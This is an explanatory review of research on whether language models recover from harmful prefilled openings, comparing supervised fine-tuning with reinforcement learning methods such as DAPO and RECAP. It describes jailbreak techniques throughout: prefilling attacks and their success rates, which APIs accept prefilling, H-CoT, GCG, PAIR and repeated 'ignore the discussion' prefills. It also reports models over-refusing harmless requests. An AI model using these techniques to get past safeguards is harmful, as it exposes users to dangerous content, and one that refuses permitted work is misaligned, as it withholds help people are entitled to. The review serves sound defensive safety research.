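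These percentages are not failure rates for single attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 115 attempts per request, a 4% chance of success per attempt gives the attacker a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A model could recover from 96% of harmful openings and still fail on almost every request against this attacker. With five attempts, a 90% success rate requires about a 37% chance per attempt. If some requests are easier to attack than others, the average chance per attempt must be higher than these figures, but the near-perfect totals still don't imply that a model fails on most attempts.

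Success rates also varied widely with the kind of opening. Across the six models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, an opening that named the topic on 47.1%, and text imitating a system message on 73.7%. Training on simple agreeable openings may therefore make models look better at recovering than they are. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

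GPT-OSS-120B resisted most openings placed in its reasoning, where all the strategies together succeeded on 25% of requests. Skipping the reasoning and prefilling the final answer succeeded on at least 99%. A strategy that imitated the model's own safety analysis but reached the wrong conclusion succeeded on 92.2%. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general strategy succeeded on 32.4% of requests, while an opening written to resemble the model's own reasoning succeeded on 54.8%. A model that recovers from one kind of opening may therefore not recover from another.

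Struppek and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's reasoning contained detailed harmful content, even if the model then refused. Some of these models did recover, if recovery is judged only by the final answer. But anyone running an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so a refusal after complete instructions doesn't keep those instructions from the user.

Neither study compared models before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether plain reinforcement learning caused the weakness or reduced it. They do show that recent training has not made recovery reliable, and that a model's ability to avoid harmful openings can differ greatly from its ability to recover from them. The difference is especially clear in Seed-OSS's results.

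### Which services accept prefilling

The developer of a closed model can reduce the need for recovery by rejecting prefilled responses, as Anthropic now does. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude Mythos Preview and all models from Claude 4.6 onward return an error if a request ends with a partly written response. Anthropic makes an exception for the fallback procedure, in which a token issued after a refusal permits a single prefill. Older models still accept prefilling, but Anthropic has deprecated all of those on its current list except Claude Haiku 4.5.

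According to *sudoLLM* (2025), a study of models whose behavior depends on the user's permissions, OpenAI's API did not allow prefilling that year. Other companies offer it because it has ordinary uses, such as making a model begin with code or follow a fixed format. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its example. Mistral's *Chat completions* documents a similar option, as does Groq, which runs open-weight models for developers. In February 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* listed the feature for several Qwen models.

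The rules affect how attack results should be read. Li and colleagues also tried their attack on commercial models and got the following success rates on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text-completion interface | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prefilled chat response | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Two Gemini 3 preview models | 0.8% and 1.5% | 83.9% and 75.8% |
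| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefilling, so its low rate suggests that a model can learn to recover from this kind of opening most of the time. GPT-5.2's result is harder to interpret because OpenAI's interface may not have treated the supplied text as the start of the response, in which case the model never had to continue from a harmful opening. Grok returned errors from a separate safety system, so its result is also weak evidence about whether the model itself can recover.

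Even when a developer rejects prefilled responses, users can still control some of the text that comes before a response. Anthropic's interface expects each request to include the earlier conversation, so a user can invent previous replies by the model, although Anthropic rejects requests if someone has edited the reasoning in the latest reply. An invented reply is probably less effective than prefilling, because the model still begins a new response, and refusal training is strongest at the first tokens of a response. Such rules can't protect open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls the whole input. After a harmful opening, protection has to come mainly from the model itself.

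### When stopping midway does more harm

Recovering sometimes means continuing the response. Young's point that stopping partway through may be worse than finishing with context applies when the later part would have made the earlier part less dangerous. For example, if a response gives the dose of a drug but stops before listing the medicines that make that dose dangerous, the reader gets the dose without the warning. The safe continuation is to give the warning and add nothing that would increase the risk.

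Agent runs raise the same problem. If a model detects halfway through changing a database that the task is harmful, stopping at once may leave the records unusable. It may need to undo the change, or leave the system in a stable state and alert a person. Such cases are less common in single responses, where unfinished text has no effect until someone uses it.

The objection is weak when the danger lies in steps the model has not yet written. If the opening only promises instructions for a weapon, stopping there is clearly better than writing them in full and adding context, because the context would not make them safe.

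Developers therefore have to decide what counts as recovery before they reward it. If the reward gives full credit for any abrupt refusal, a model can learn to stop abruptly even when giving a warning or ending the task in an orderly way would do less harm. A reward based on the finished response or the state of the system after the run could distinguish these cases, but it requires a judge that can assess the consequences of both stopping and continuing.

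## What comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised training show

If plain reinforcement learning teaches recovery, models trained with it should turn back from harmful openings more often than models trained only with SFT, or still turn back after longer openings. Peng and colleagues ran the closest comparison. They mainly studied a method that starts rollouts from harmful reasoning, but they also trained ordinary SFT and DAPO versions of each model on the same dataset. The DAPO versions recovered much more often than the SFT versions. They were also safer when given no opening, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was specific to recovery.

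### Two models trained on the same data

Peng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-distilled versions of Llama-8B and Qwen-14B on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that tend to draw unnecessary refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. To test recovery, they gave the models each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests and prefilled the response with 200 words of a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning about that request. GPT-4o judged the final answers, and the table gives the share it judged safe, averaged over three runs.

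| Model | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT with prefilled reasoning | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, untrained | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 60.8% |
| Llama-8B, SFT | 73.5% | 57.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% |
| Llama-8B, DAPO | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen-14B, untrained | 68.7% | 49.2% | 34.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-14B, SFT | 85.4% | 59.1% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen-14B, DAPO | 99.0% | 80.5% | 77.6% | 67.9% |

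With prefilled reasoning, DAPO leads SFT by 22 percentage points for Llama and 21 for Qwen. With 313 requests, chance would typically move such a gap by about 4 points, so it is unlikely to explain the lead.

Other supervised datasets did not close the gap. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on STAR-1, a small set of carefully filtered safety reasoning, and on SafeChain, which is much larger. The three supervised versions of Llama scored between 68.1% and 77.0% without prefilling, but only between 57.5% and 60.4% with it. Qwen's scores with prefilling were between 55.0% and 59.1%.

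The Backtracking method uses SFT and DPO to teach a model to write a special reset token when a response goes wrong and then start again. Despite this explicit practice at recovery, the Llama version scored 67.5% with prefilled reasoning, 12 points below plain DAPO.

### Recovery or general safety

DAPO gives the Llama model about the same lead without prefilling (23 points) as with it (22). For Qwen, the lead grows from 14 points without prefilling to 21 with it.

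Some of the prefilled reasoning may have been harmless. The weak model that wrote it gave safe answers to 14% of the requests. Suppose that a share f of the openings were harmless and that the trained models treated them like no opening at all. Then

lead with prefilling = f × (lead without prefilling) + (1 − f) × (lead after harmful openings)

For Llama, f would have to be 93% for DAPO to have no lead after harmful openings. For Qwen, no value of f would eliminate DAPO's lead, because the lead with prefilling is the larger of the two. The DAPO models therefore very likely recovered more often from harmful openings.

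It is less clear whether reinforcement learning improved recovery more than it improved safety in general. One test is how much prefilling raises attack success. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports attack success before and during prefilling. For most base models, the increase was smaller after supervised training that taught them a safe role than after ordinary SFT, so the increase can differ even between two supervised methods.

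In Peng and colleagues' results, prefilling lowered the share of safe responses by 12.8 points for the untrained Llama model, 16.0 after SFT and 17.6 after DAPO. For Qwen, the drops were 19.5, 26.3 and 18.5 points. By this measure, Llama was slightly more sensitive to prefilling after DAPO than after SFT, while Qwen was clearly less sensitive.

The result for Qwen is partly a ceiling effect. After SFT, Qwen was already safe on 85.4% of ordinary requests, so DAPO could beat SFT by at most 14.6 points. The percentage reduction in harmful answers avoids this limit. Without prefilling, the DAPO version of Llama gave 88% fewer harmful answers than the SFT version, but only 51% fewer with prefilling. For Qwen, the reductions were 93% and 52%. By this measure, reinforcement learning helped more when the model wrote the whole response itself, as one would expect if it mainly taught the models to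 avoid harmful openings and improved recovery partly as a side effect.

Peng and colleagues also applied DAPO to Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model that was already safe on 95.2% of StrongREJECT requests. With prefilled reasoning, its safe share rose only from 76.7% to 80.2%, a change about as large as chance could produce. (This assumes that both scores come from the same release of Qwen3-4B, as seems likely.) The Llama model had gained 34 points in the same test. The small gain for Qwen3-4B fits the argument that a model which rarely opens harmfully gets little practice at recovery. Qwen3-4B also had less room to improve, though about a fifth of its answers were still harmful after training. The model did become more inclined to refuse, as the share of harmless but suspicious-looking XSTest requests that it answered helpfully fell from 84% to 72%.

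### Adversarial prompts that need no prefilling

On the 500 expert-written prompts in Fortress, SFT beat DAPO by 5 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen. Two other reinforcement learning runs on Llama also scored below SFT's 74.3%. GRPO scored 64.3%, and DAPO with a simple safe-or-harmful reward scored 66.9%. On WildJailbreak, DAPO beat SFT by 1 point for Llama and 8 for Qwen.

These results also limit what the prefilled test can tell us. The share of harmful openings a model recovers from can't exceed the share of its answers that are safe, even if every response opens harmfully. The DAPO version of Llama was safe on 68.9% of Fortress prompts, so it recovered from at most 68.9% of its own harmful openings there, 10 points below its score with prefilled reasoning. The same limit for Qwen is 67.9%, compared with 80.5% in the prefilled test. Fortress has its own scoring rubrics, but the limits from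 WildJailbreak, which uses the same judge as the prefilled test, are also lower than the prefilled scores.

The prefilled test therefore overstates how well these models recover after an adversarial prompt has misled them. The 200 prefilled words came from a weak model reasoning about a plain request, which still looked harmful. An adversarial prompt disguises the request, and the disguise that caused the harmful opening is still there when the model needs to recover.

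Peng and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for 3D-printing designs and spells out the name of a firearm part in circled letters. The DAPO model decoded the letters correctly, but it went on reasoning about which designs the user wanted when it should have stopped.

### Longer and better-disguised openings

Zhang and colleagues tested recovery at more depths, using the models' own unsafe reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points plain DAPO added to each model's recovery rate.

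| Model | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 250 tokens | 500 tokens | 750 tokens | All the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based DeepSeek, 7B | +17.6 | +16.0 | +6.1 | +4.6 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| Llama-based DeepSeek, 8B | +34.9 | +36.6 | +25.2 | +12.2 | +10.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +49.1 | +44.4 | +42.4 | +36.8 | +36.8 | +37.8 |

For the two DeepSeek models, most of the benefit disappeared by 500 tokens. Qwen3-8B kept about three quarters of its gain even when the researchers supplied all of the unsafe reasoning. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 100 to 130 openings per model, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek models is much larger. Young's argument about the harm horizon suggests that the benefit should decline with depth, though Qwen3-8B's result shows that the decline need not be steep.

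The depth test compares DAPO only with the untrained models, so it can't show whether SFT would have worked to the same depth. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), which studied other kinds of training, reports that models tend to become more vulnerable as the prefilled text gets longer unless their training data includes refusals after harmful openings. It also found that DPO protected models from prefilling less well than SFT on safe answers did. DPO's results were closer to those of negative preference optimization, which only makes harmful answers less likely and doesn't supply a refusal. However, DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses, so this result doesn't directly apply to on-policy reinforcement learning, which can also reward refusals that the model writes itself.

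Zhang and colleagues compared SFT and DAPO on H-CoT, an attack on reasoning models that uses an especially difficult kind of opening. The attacker supplies reasoning that looks benign and introduces the harmful purpose gradually, so the request seems less serious than it is. The researchers tested the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on examples written for DeepSeek-R1 itself.

| Training | Safe answers, Qwen-based model | Safe answers, Llama-based model |
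|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| DAPO | 3.0% | 1.0% |

DAPO has the highest scores, but the differences are tiny. The scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 responses per model. If so, 3.0% is six safe answers and 1.0% is two. The same DAPO models gave safe answers to 95.6% and 99.3% of ordinary StrongREJECT requests. Both kinds of training had taught the models to refuse direct requests, but not to recover from reasoning that hides the harm.

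### Attacks aimed at the start of the reasoning

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning, starting both from a Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct model that had received a short round of SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. One copy of this model then had more SFT, with eight DeepSeek-R1 responses to each prompt. Another was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using eight of its own responses to each prompt. Both copies used the same prompts and about the same computing power. The reinforcement learning version is called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety).

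Kim and colleagues attacked both models with PAIR and GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request until the target complies. GCG searches for added characters that make the target begin with chosen words. They aimed GCG at the position where the reasoning would start, so a successful attack made the model write a harmful opening instead of reasoning. The comparison below covers models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

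| Attack | Responses that ended their reasoning properly, TARS | Responses that ended their reasoning properly, SFT | Safe share of those responses, TARS | Safe share of those responses, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% | 91.9% | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| PAIR | 99.9% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 73.0% |

In responses that ended their reasoning properly, TARS led by 10 points under GCG, which targets the opening, and by 21 under PAIR. Reinforcement learning therefore helped less when the attack targeted the opening. Peng and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern in the share of harmful answers that DAPO prevented.

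GCG also disrupted the format of the TARS model's responses much more often than the SFT model's. Among responses that never ended their reasoning, 83.8% from TARS and 78.9% from SFT were safe, but the SFT figure is based on only 8% of that model's responses. Over all responses to GCG, the safe share works out to about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT.

The TARS model sometimes recovered from a harmful opening, writing "Sure, here's a guide to" and then refusing. In other responses, it wrote a complete harmful answer in place of its reasoning, then gave a safe answer after the marker that ends the reasoning. Kim and colleagues counted these responses as safe because they judged only the text after that marker when there was one.

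Part of the protection came from reasoning rather than from reinforcement learning. SFT with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning under the GCG attack, but less safe under the PAIR attack. A model that reasons first can still refuse at the start of its answer, even if an attack has taken over its reasoning.

The choice of training prompts probably helped TARS as well. Kim and colleagues included adversarial prompts developed by attacking the model after its first round of SFT, so the model's rollouts probably contained more harmful openings than direct requests would have produced. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter, because the model had learned to refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. The researchers prevented this simplest form of avoidance by mixing in harmless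 prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness.

### Less uncertainty during unsafe reasoning

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained two reasoning models on the STAR-1 prompts, using either SFT on the dataset's answers or reinforcement learning with a reward model. Reinforcement learning gave slightly better results on both of their safety benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based DeepSeek model, the AttaQ score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 with SFT and to 0.78 with reinforcement learning. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.59 with SFT and to 0.66 with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning scored 0.03 higher than SFT on AttaQ and 0.07 higher on AIR-Bench.

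To explain the improvement, Jia and colleagues looked at words such as "wait" and "but", where a model often reconsiders its reasoning. They took passages containing these words from the untrained DeepSeek model's responses, made all three versions of the model follow the same text, and measured the entropy of the next-token prediction:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as it spreads its probability over more alternatives. On unsafe prompts, the average was 0.24 bits for the untrained model, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning suppresses unsafe exploration, so that the model considers fewer harmful directions.

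This explanation is about avoidance more than recovery, and entropy can't show either. The choice between refusing and complying has an entropy of 0.08 bits whether a model has a 99% chance of refusing or a 99% chance of complying. Lower entropy could therefore mean that the model has become more likely to refuse or that it has become less likely to change course after a harmful opening. SFT also produced most of the drop, and entropy with reinforcement learning was only 0.03 bits lower than with SFT.

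The experiment came close to measuring recovery because it made the trained models continue text that another model had written. Measuring how likely the models were to turn to a refusal at the same positions would show whether they had settled on refusing or continuing. Jia and colleagues say they did not test targeted adversarial attacks.

### Comparing stages of the same training process

Since reinforcement learning usually follows SFT, researchers can also compare a model before and after the later stages. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, makes this comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers applied Gemini's SFT to versions that had finished only pretraining, then compared them with the production models. The SFT-only and production models had very similar results on most safety-related tests, including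 how often they gave unsafe responses to harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones.

If reinforcement learning made little difference to those rates, it may have had few harmful responses left to learn from, or it may have concentrated on other skills. One commenter suggested that the safety part of Gemini's reinforcement learning was ineffective. Another asked whether SFT included training on the outputs of a model given special instructions. If the SFT data came from models that had already had reinforcement learning, the SFT-only versions could have already reflected some of its effects. Google DeepMind limits its conclusion to Gemini and describes no test with prefilling, so the result doesn't show whether the later stages improved recovery.

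*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined twelve checkpoints (saved versions) of the openly documented OLMo 3 7B. One branch of the model's training produces a chat model, Instruct, and another produces a reasoning model, Think. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on two benchmarks.

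| Stage | Instruct, SorryBench | Think, SorryBench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

SFT accounted for nearly all the improvement. DPO then made both branches less safe, and reinforcement learning partly reversed this on SorryBench. Only the Think model on SorryBench ended with a lower unsafe rate than it had after SFT. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* warns against attributing the differences to reasoning training alone, because the stages used different data and objectives. The same caution applies to reinforcement learning.

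These rates come from ordinary benchmark requests, so they don't measure recovery. But the checkpoints are public, so researchers could prefill harmful openings of several lengths at each stage and see where recovery improves or declines.

### Differences that could explain the results

The quality of the supervised training varies a great deal between studies. Peng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both fine-tuned the Llama-based DeepSeek model on STAR-1 and tested it on StrongREJECT. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 77.0% of requests in the first study and 99.8% in the second. The studies used different judges, but the model's scores before fine-tuning were much closer, at 57.8% and 51.4%, and the first study's score was higher. Differences in the fine-tuning are therefore a likely cause of the later gap.

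In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SFT with STAR-1 matched or slightly beat DAPO on StrongREJECT for all three models. Some of DAPO's lead in Peng and colleagues' comparison, with or without prefilling, may therefore come from a weak SFT baseline. But the STAR-1 version of the Qwen-based DeepSeek model answered only 73.6% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 95.2% for the DAPO version, so part of its apparent safety came from refusing too much.

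SFT also depends on how well the example answers suit the model. Jia and colleagues found that training on STAR-1, whose answers came from DeepSeek-R1, raised the safety score of a DeepSeek-distilled model by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview by only 0.02. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model learns from its own answers. Even when both methods use the same prompts, the comparison isn't fully equal, because SFT trains the model on particular written answers, while DAPO in Peng and colleagues' experiments scored sixteen new responses to each prompt.

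The comparisons that test reinforcement learning after a harmful opening all use reasoning models and place the opening in the reasoning, which leaves the model free to refuse at the start of its answer. Peng and colleagues replaced all of the reasoning with unsafe text and made the DAPO models answer immediately. Llama was still safe 70.3% of the time and Qwen 73.5%, compared with 79.2% and 80.5% when they were given only 200 words of unsafe reasoning and could continue reasoning from there. Most of the safe answers therefore didn't require the model to change course while reasoning.

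A chat model that must continue a harmful answer has no such fresh start, and Struppek and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-120B show how much harder recovery can then be. Qi and colleagues prefilled answers at several depths but did not compare SFT with reinforcement learning.

The scoring also doesn't show when a model recovers, because the automated labels apply only to the final answer. A model that recovers after one harmful sentence gets the same score as one that reasons through an entire harmful plan before refusing. Jia and colleagues found that an untrained DeepSeek-distilled model scored much lower for safety when they judged its reasoning and answer together than when they judged the answer alone. The automated labels are probably reliable for final answers, since human annotators judged 82.0% of a sample of responses from Peng and colleagues' DAPO model safe and GPT-4o judged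 82.4% safe.

Researchers could make a better comparison by training one copy of a model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning, then choosing versions that are equally safe without prefilling. They could prefill both the reasoning and the answer at several depths, and record where each model starts to recover and whether its final answer is safe. They would also need more openings than Zhang and colleagues appear to have used. A study needs nearly 400 openings per model at each depth to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates of 50% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

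## Starting reinforcement learning from harmful openings

If a model rarely writes harmful openings, a developer can supply them so that the model still practices recovery. In a prefix-conditioned rollout, the model receives a prompt plus a harmful opening, writes the rest, and is trained only on the tokens it wrote. Two methods do this with models that reason before they answer. RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), from Peng and colleagues, takes its openings from a weaker model. Self-ReSET, from Zhang and colleagues, collects them from the model being trained.

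### Choosing where the learner starts

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, explained why on-policy learning neglects states that the learner seldom visits. The gradient of the expected reward is a sum over states:

gradient = Σ_s d(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the learner visits state s, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a there, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect afterwards. A state with a tiny d(s) contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however badly the learner behaves in it. In one of the paper's examples, a learner initially spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in another. As it learns to stay in the first state, the share of time it spends in the second falls to about one in ten million, and its reward stops improving for a very long time.

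Kakade and Langford's remedy is a restart distribution μ, which lets the designer choose the states from which the learner starts. The learner then maximizes the average reward it can expect from states drawn from μ. A perfect learner would do equally well under any μ, but they warn that a learner with limited capacity may do well from the chosen states and poorly from the ordinary starting point.

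A language model can start from any partial text it is given, whereas a robot can't easily be restarted in the middle of a fall. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, used such restarts to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Their algorithm picks a random point in a human-written summary, has the model finish the summary from there, and updates the model with PPO. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for ordinary PPO. In a test with one run per setting, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 60.7% of the time with no restarts, 66.5% when half the rollouts started partway through a summary, and 68.5% when all of them did.

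Chang and colleagues prove that their algorithm can do at least as well as any policy whose text the dataset covers. The older guarantee similarly requires an oracle for the states that an optimal learner visits, according to *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an online overview of such results. The reason to train from harmful openings is that attackers supply them, so the model has to handle them as starting states. Neither guarantee is a reason to restart from these openings, because a well-behaved model hardly ever reaches them on its own.

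The two-step model of avoidance and recovery gives a sense of how much restarts can change. As before, a is the probability that the model opens harmfully and r is the probability that it then recovers. If a share s of the rollouts start after a supplied opening, the model maximizes

(1 − s) · [1 − a(1 − r)] + s · r

and the gradient for the recovery logit is

r(1 − r) · [(1 − s)a + s]

Without restarts, this gradient shrinks as a shrinks. When a is 0.001, starting half the rollouts after an opening makes the gradient about 500 times larger. If the model recovers from 5% of openings, 56% of the groups that start from an opening contain both a recovery and a failure, whereas plain reinforcement learning would produce about one such group in 88,000. For supplied openings, the gradient is the same as the gradient of Young's recovery penalty.

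The gradient for avoidance has size (1 − s) · a(1 − a)(1 − r), so it shrinks to zero as r approaches 1. If a model always recovered, this reward would not train it to stop writing harmful openings.

### Openings from a weaker model

Peng and colleagues first measured how closely models follow reasoning they did not write. They had models continue from the first 200 words of reasoning written by two other models, the least safe (1.5 billion parameters) and the safest (32 billion) of the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models. The table gives the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT.

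| Model | With its own reasoning | After the 1.5B model's reasoning | After the 32B model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The models tended to follow the supplied reasoning, whether it was safe or unsafe. Qwen3-4B became less safe in both cases because its own reasoning was safer than either model's. The 32-billion-parameter model was safer than the Llama model when it wrote all its own reasoning, but less safe after the weak model's reasoning. Its accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics benchmark also fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued the weak model's work.

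RECAP prepares its openings before training. The DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B writes five pieces of reasoning for each harmful prompt. RECAP then selects a piece that LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, labels unsafe or, if there is none, the piece LlamaGuard rates least likely to be safe. The first 500 words of the selected piece become the opening.

For harmless prompts, the openings are over-cautious instead of harmful. Peng and colleagues took them from another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, which they had fine-tuned on refusals until it refused too readily. In one example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the supplied reasoning concludes that the model should refuse. A model trained with plain DAPO went on to refuse, while the RECAP model explained how to stop the process.

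Half of the safety prompts, both harmful and harmless, come with an opening, but none of the mathematics prompts do. Training otherwise follows DAPO, with sixteen rollouts per prompt. A classifier scores the final answers to harmful prompts, and a language model checks whether harmless requests received an answer, but neither scores the reasoning.

The loss covers only the tokens after the opening. If it included the opening, training on a rollout that recovered and earned a high reward would also make the harmful opening more likely. Much of this effect would cancel within a group, because all sixteen rollouts share the same opening and their advantages add up to zero, but excluding the opening from the loss removes it completely.

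About 500 of the 1,000 harmful prompts come with a harmful opening, so one pass through the prompts gives the model about 8,000 rollouts in which to practice recovery. A model that relied on its own openings and opened harmfully 0.1% of the time would get about sixteen.

The next table compares RECAP with plain DAPO on the same prompts. The last row gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered, and the other rows give the share of safe answers.

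| Test | Llama-8B, DAPO | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, DAPO | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| StrongREJECT, 200 words of reasoning prefilled | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| StrongREJECT, all reasoning replaced | 70.3% | 98.1% | 73.5% | 96.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Fortress | 68.9% | 86.8% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
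| XSTest | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

With 200 words prefilled, training with RECAP left at least 90% fewer harmful answers than training with plain DAPO. The test openings came from a different model than the training openings, but both models had DeepSeek-R1 as their teacher.

The gains on WildJailbreak and Fortress matter more for ordinary use, because those tests don't supply an opening. RECAP removed about 60% of the remaining harmful answers on WildJailbreak and 38% to 58% on Fortress, where it also beat the SFT models that had outscored plain DAPO. On attacks that disguise a request as a code-completion task, the Llama model's share of safe answers rose from 52–63% to 79–85%. Practicing recovery therefore seems to help when an adversarial prompt leads the model to write the harmful opening itself.

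Peng and colleagues also prefilled the model repeatedly within one response. After the model had reasoned and answered, they told it to ignore the discussion so far and supplied the harmful reasoning again. By the third round, safe responses had fallen from 79.2% to 69.7% for the DAPO version of Llama and from 98.7% to 97.4% for the RECAP version.

Recovery often came late. Of the responses in which the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning after a supplied opening, only 31% first did so in the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, and 12% first did so in the last quarter. The reward depends on the final answer, so it does not favor recovering early.

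### How many openings, how long and of what kind

Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts that came with an opening, using the Llama model and leaving harmless prompts without one.

| Harmful prompts with an opening | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 69.2% | 71.3% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 92.0% |
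| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% |

Peng and colleagues chose to supply an opening 50% of the time as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness, but 75% was safer on all three safety tests in the table. Supplying one every time lowered scores on both sets of adversarial prompts compared with 75%, though the scores stayed slightly above those at 50%. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the model never learning to start reasoning safely by itself. Kakade and Langford warned about this danger, which arises because all the harmful-prompt training starts from the chosen states instead of the ordinary one. Recovery from prefilled reasoning kept improving up to 100%.

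The share of safe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 73.9% with 100-word openings to 79.5% with 300 words and 83.7% with 500. At 700 words it fell to 80.6%, and the share of harmless XSTest requests answered fell from 91.2% to 86.8%. On Fortress, however, 700 words gave the best result, at 86.5% compared with 83.0% for 500 words. The results for 500 and 700 words differ by only a few points on each benchmark, so 500 words is a reasonable default but not clearly the best length.

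The kind of opening made the largest difference. On WildJailbreak, a separate set of harmful prompts, 89.5% of responses were safe after training with unsafe openings, compared with 63.4% after training with no openings and 33.9% after training with safe openings. Safe openings also reduced the score on ordinary StrongREJECT requests from 97.4% to 71.9%.

In summarization, by contrast, starting from good text every time worked best. The two results are consistent if a starting state is useful only while the outcome is undecided. A summary that starts well can still end well or badly, so rollouts earn different rewards and the model can learn from the difference. After safe reasoning about a harmful request, nearly every rollout ends in a refusal and earns about the same reward. The model then gets little practice at reaching safe reasoning from the prompt or at recovering from unsafe reasoning.

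*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea more directly, in mathematics. It uses problems that a model already solves nearly every time, much as a safety-trained model refuses harmful requests nearly every time. The researchers sampled 128 solutions to each of 7,500 problems and found 2,147 with between one and seven wrong solutions. For each of these, they cut one wrong solution at nine different points and had the model continue from each cut. They kept the cut that brought the model's success rate closest to 50%.

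They chose one half because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is

√(p(1 − p))

where p is the chance of success, and this is largest at p = 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 40.6% to only 40.7%. Starting from the cut solutions raised it to 44.5%, slightly more than training on the same number of new, harder problems did (44.0%). The exact cut mattered little. Aiming for a success rate of 25% or 75% gave 44.2% and 43.9%, and simply cutting every wrong solution in half gave 44.3%.

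The training made the model somewhat more likely to abandon correct reasoning that someone else had supplied. The equivalent in safety would be interrupting a good answer to a harmless request, which RECAP trains against with over-cautious openings.

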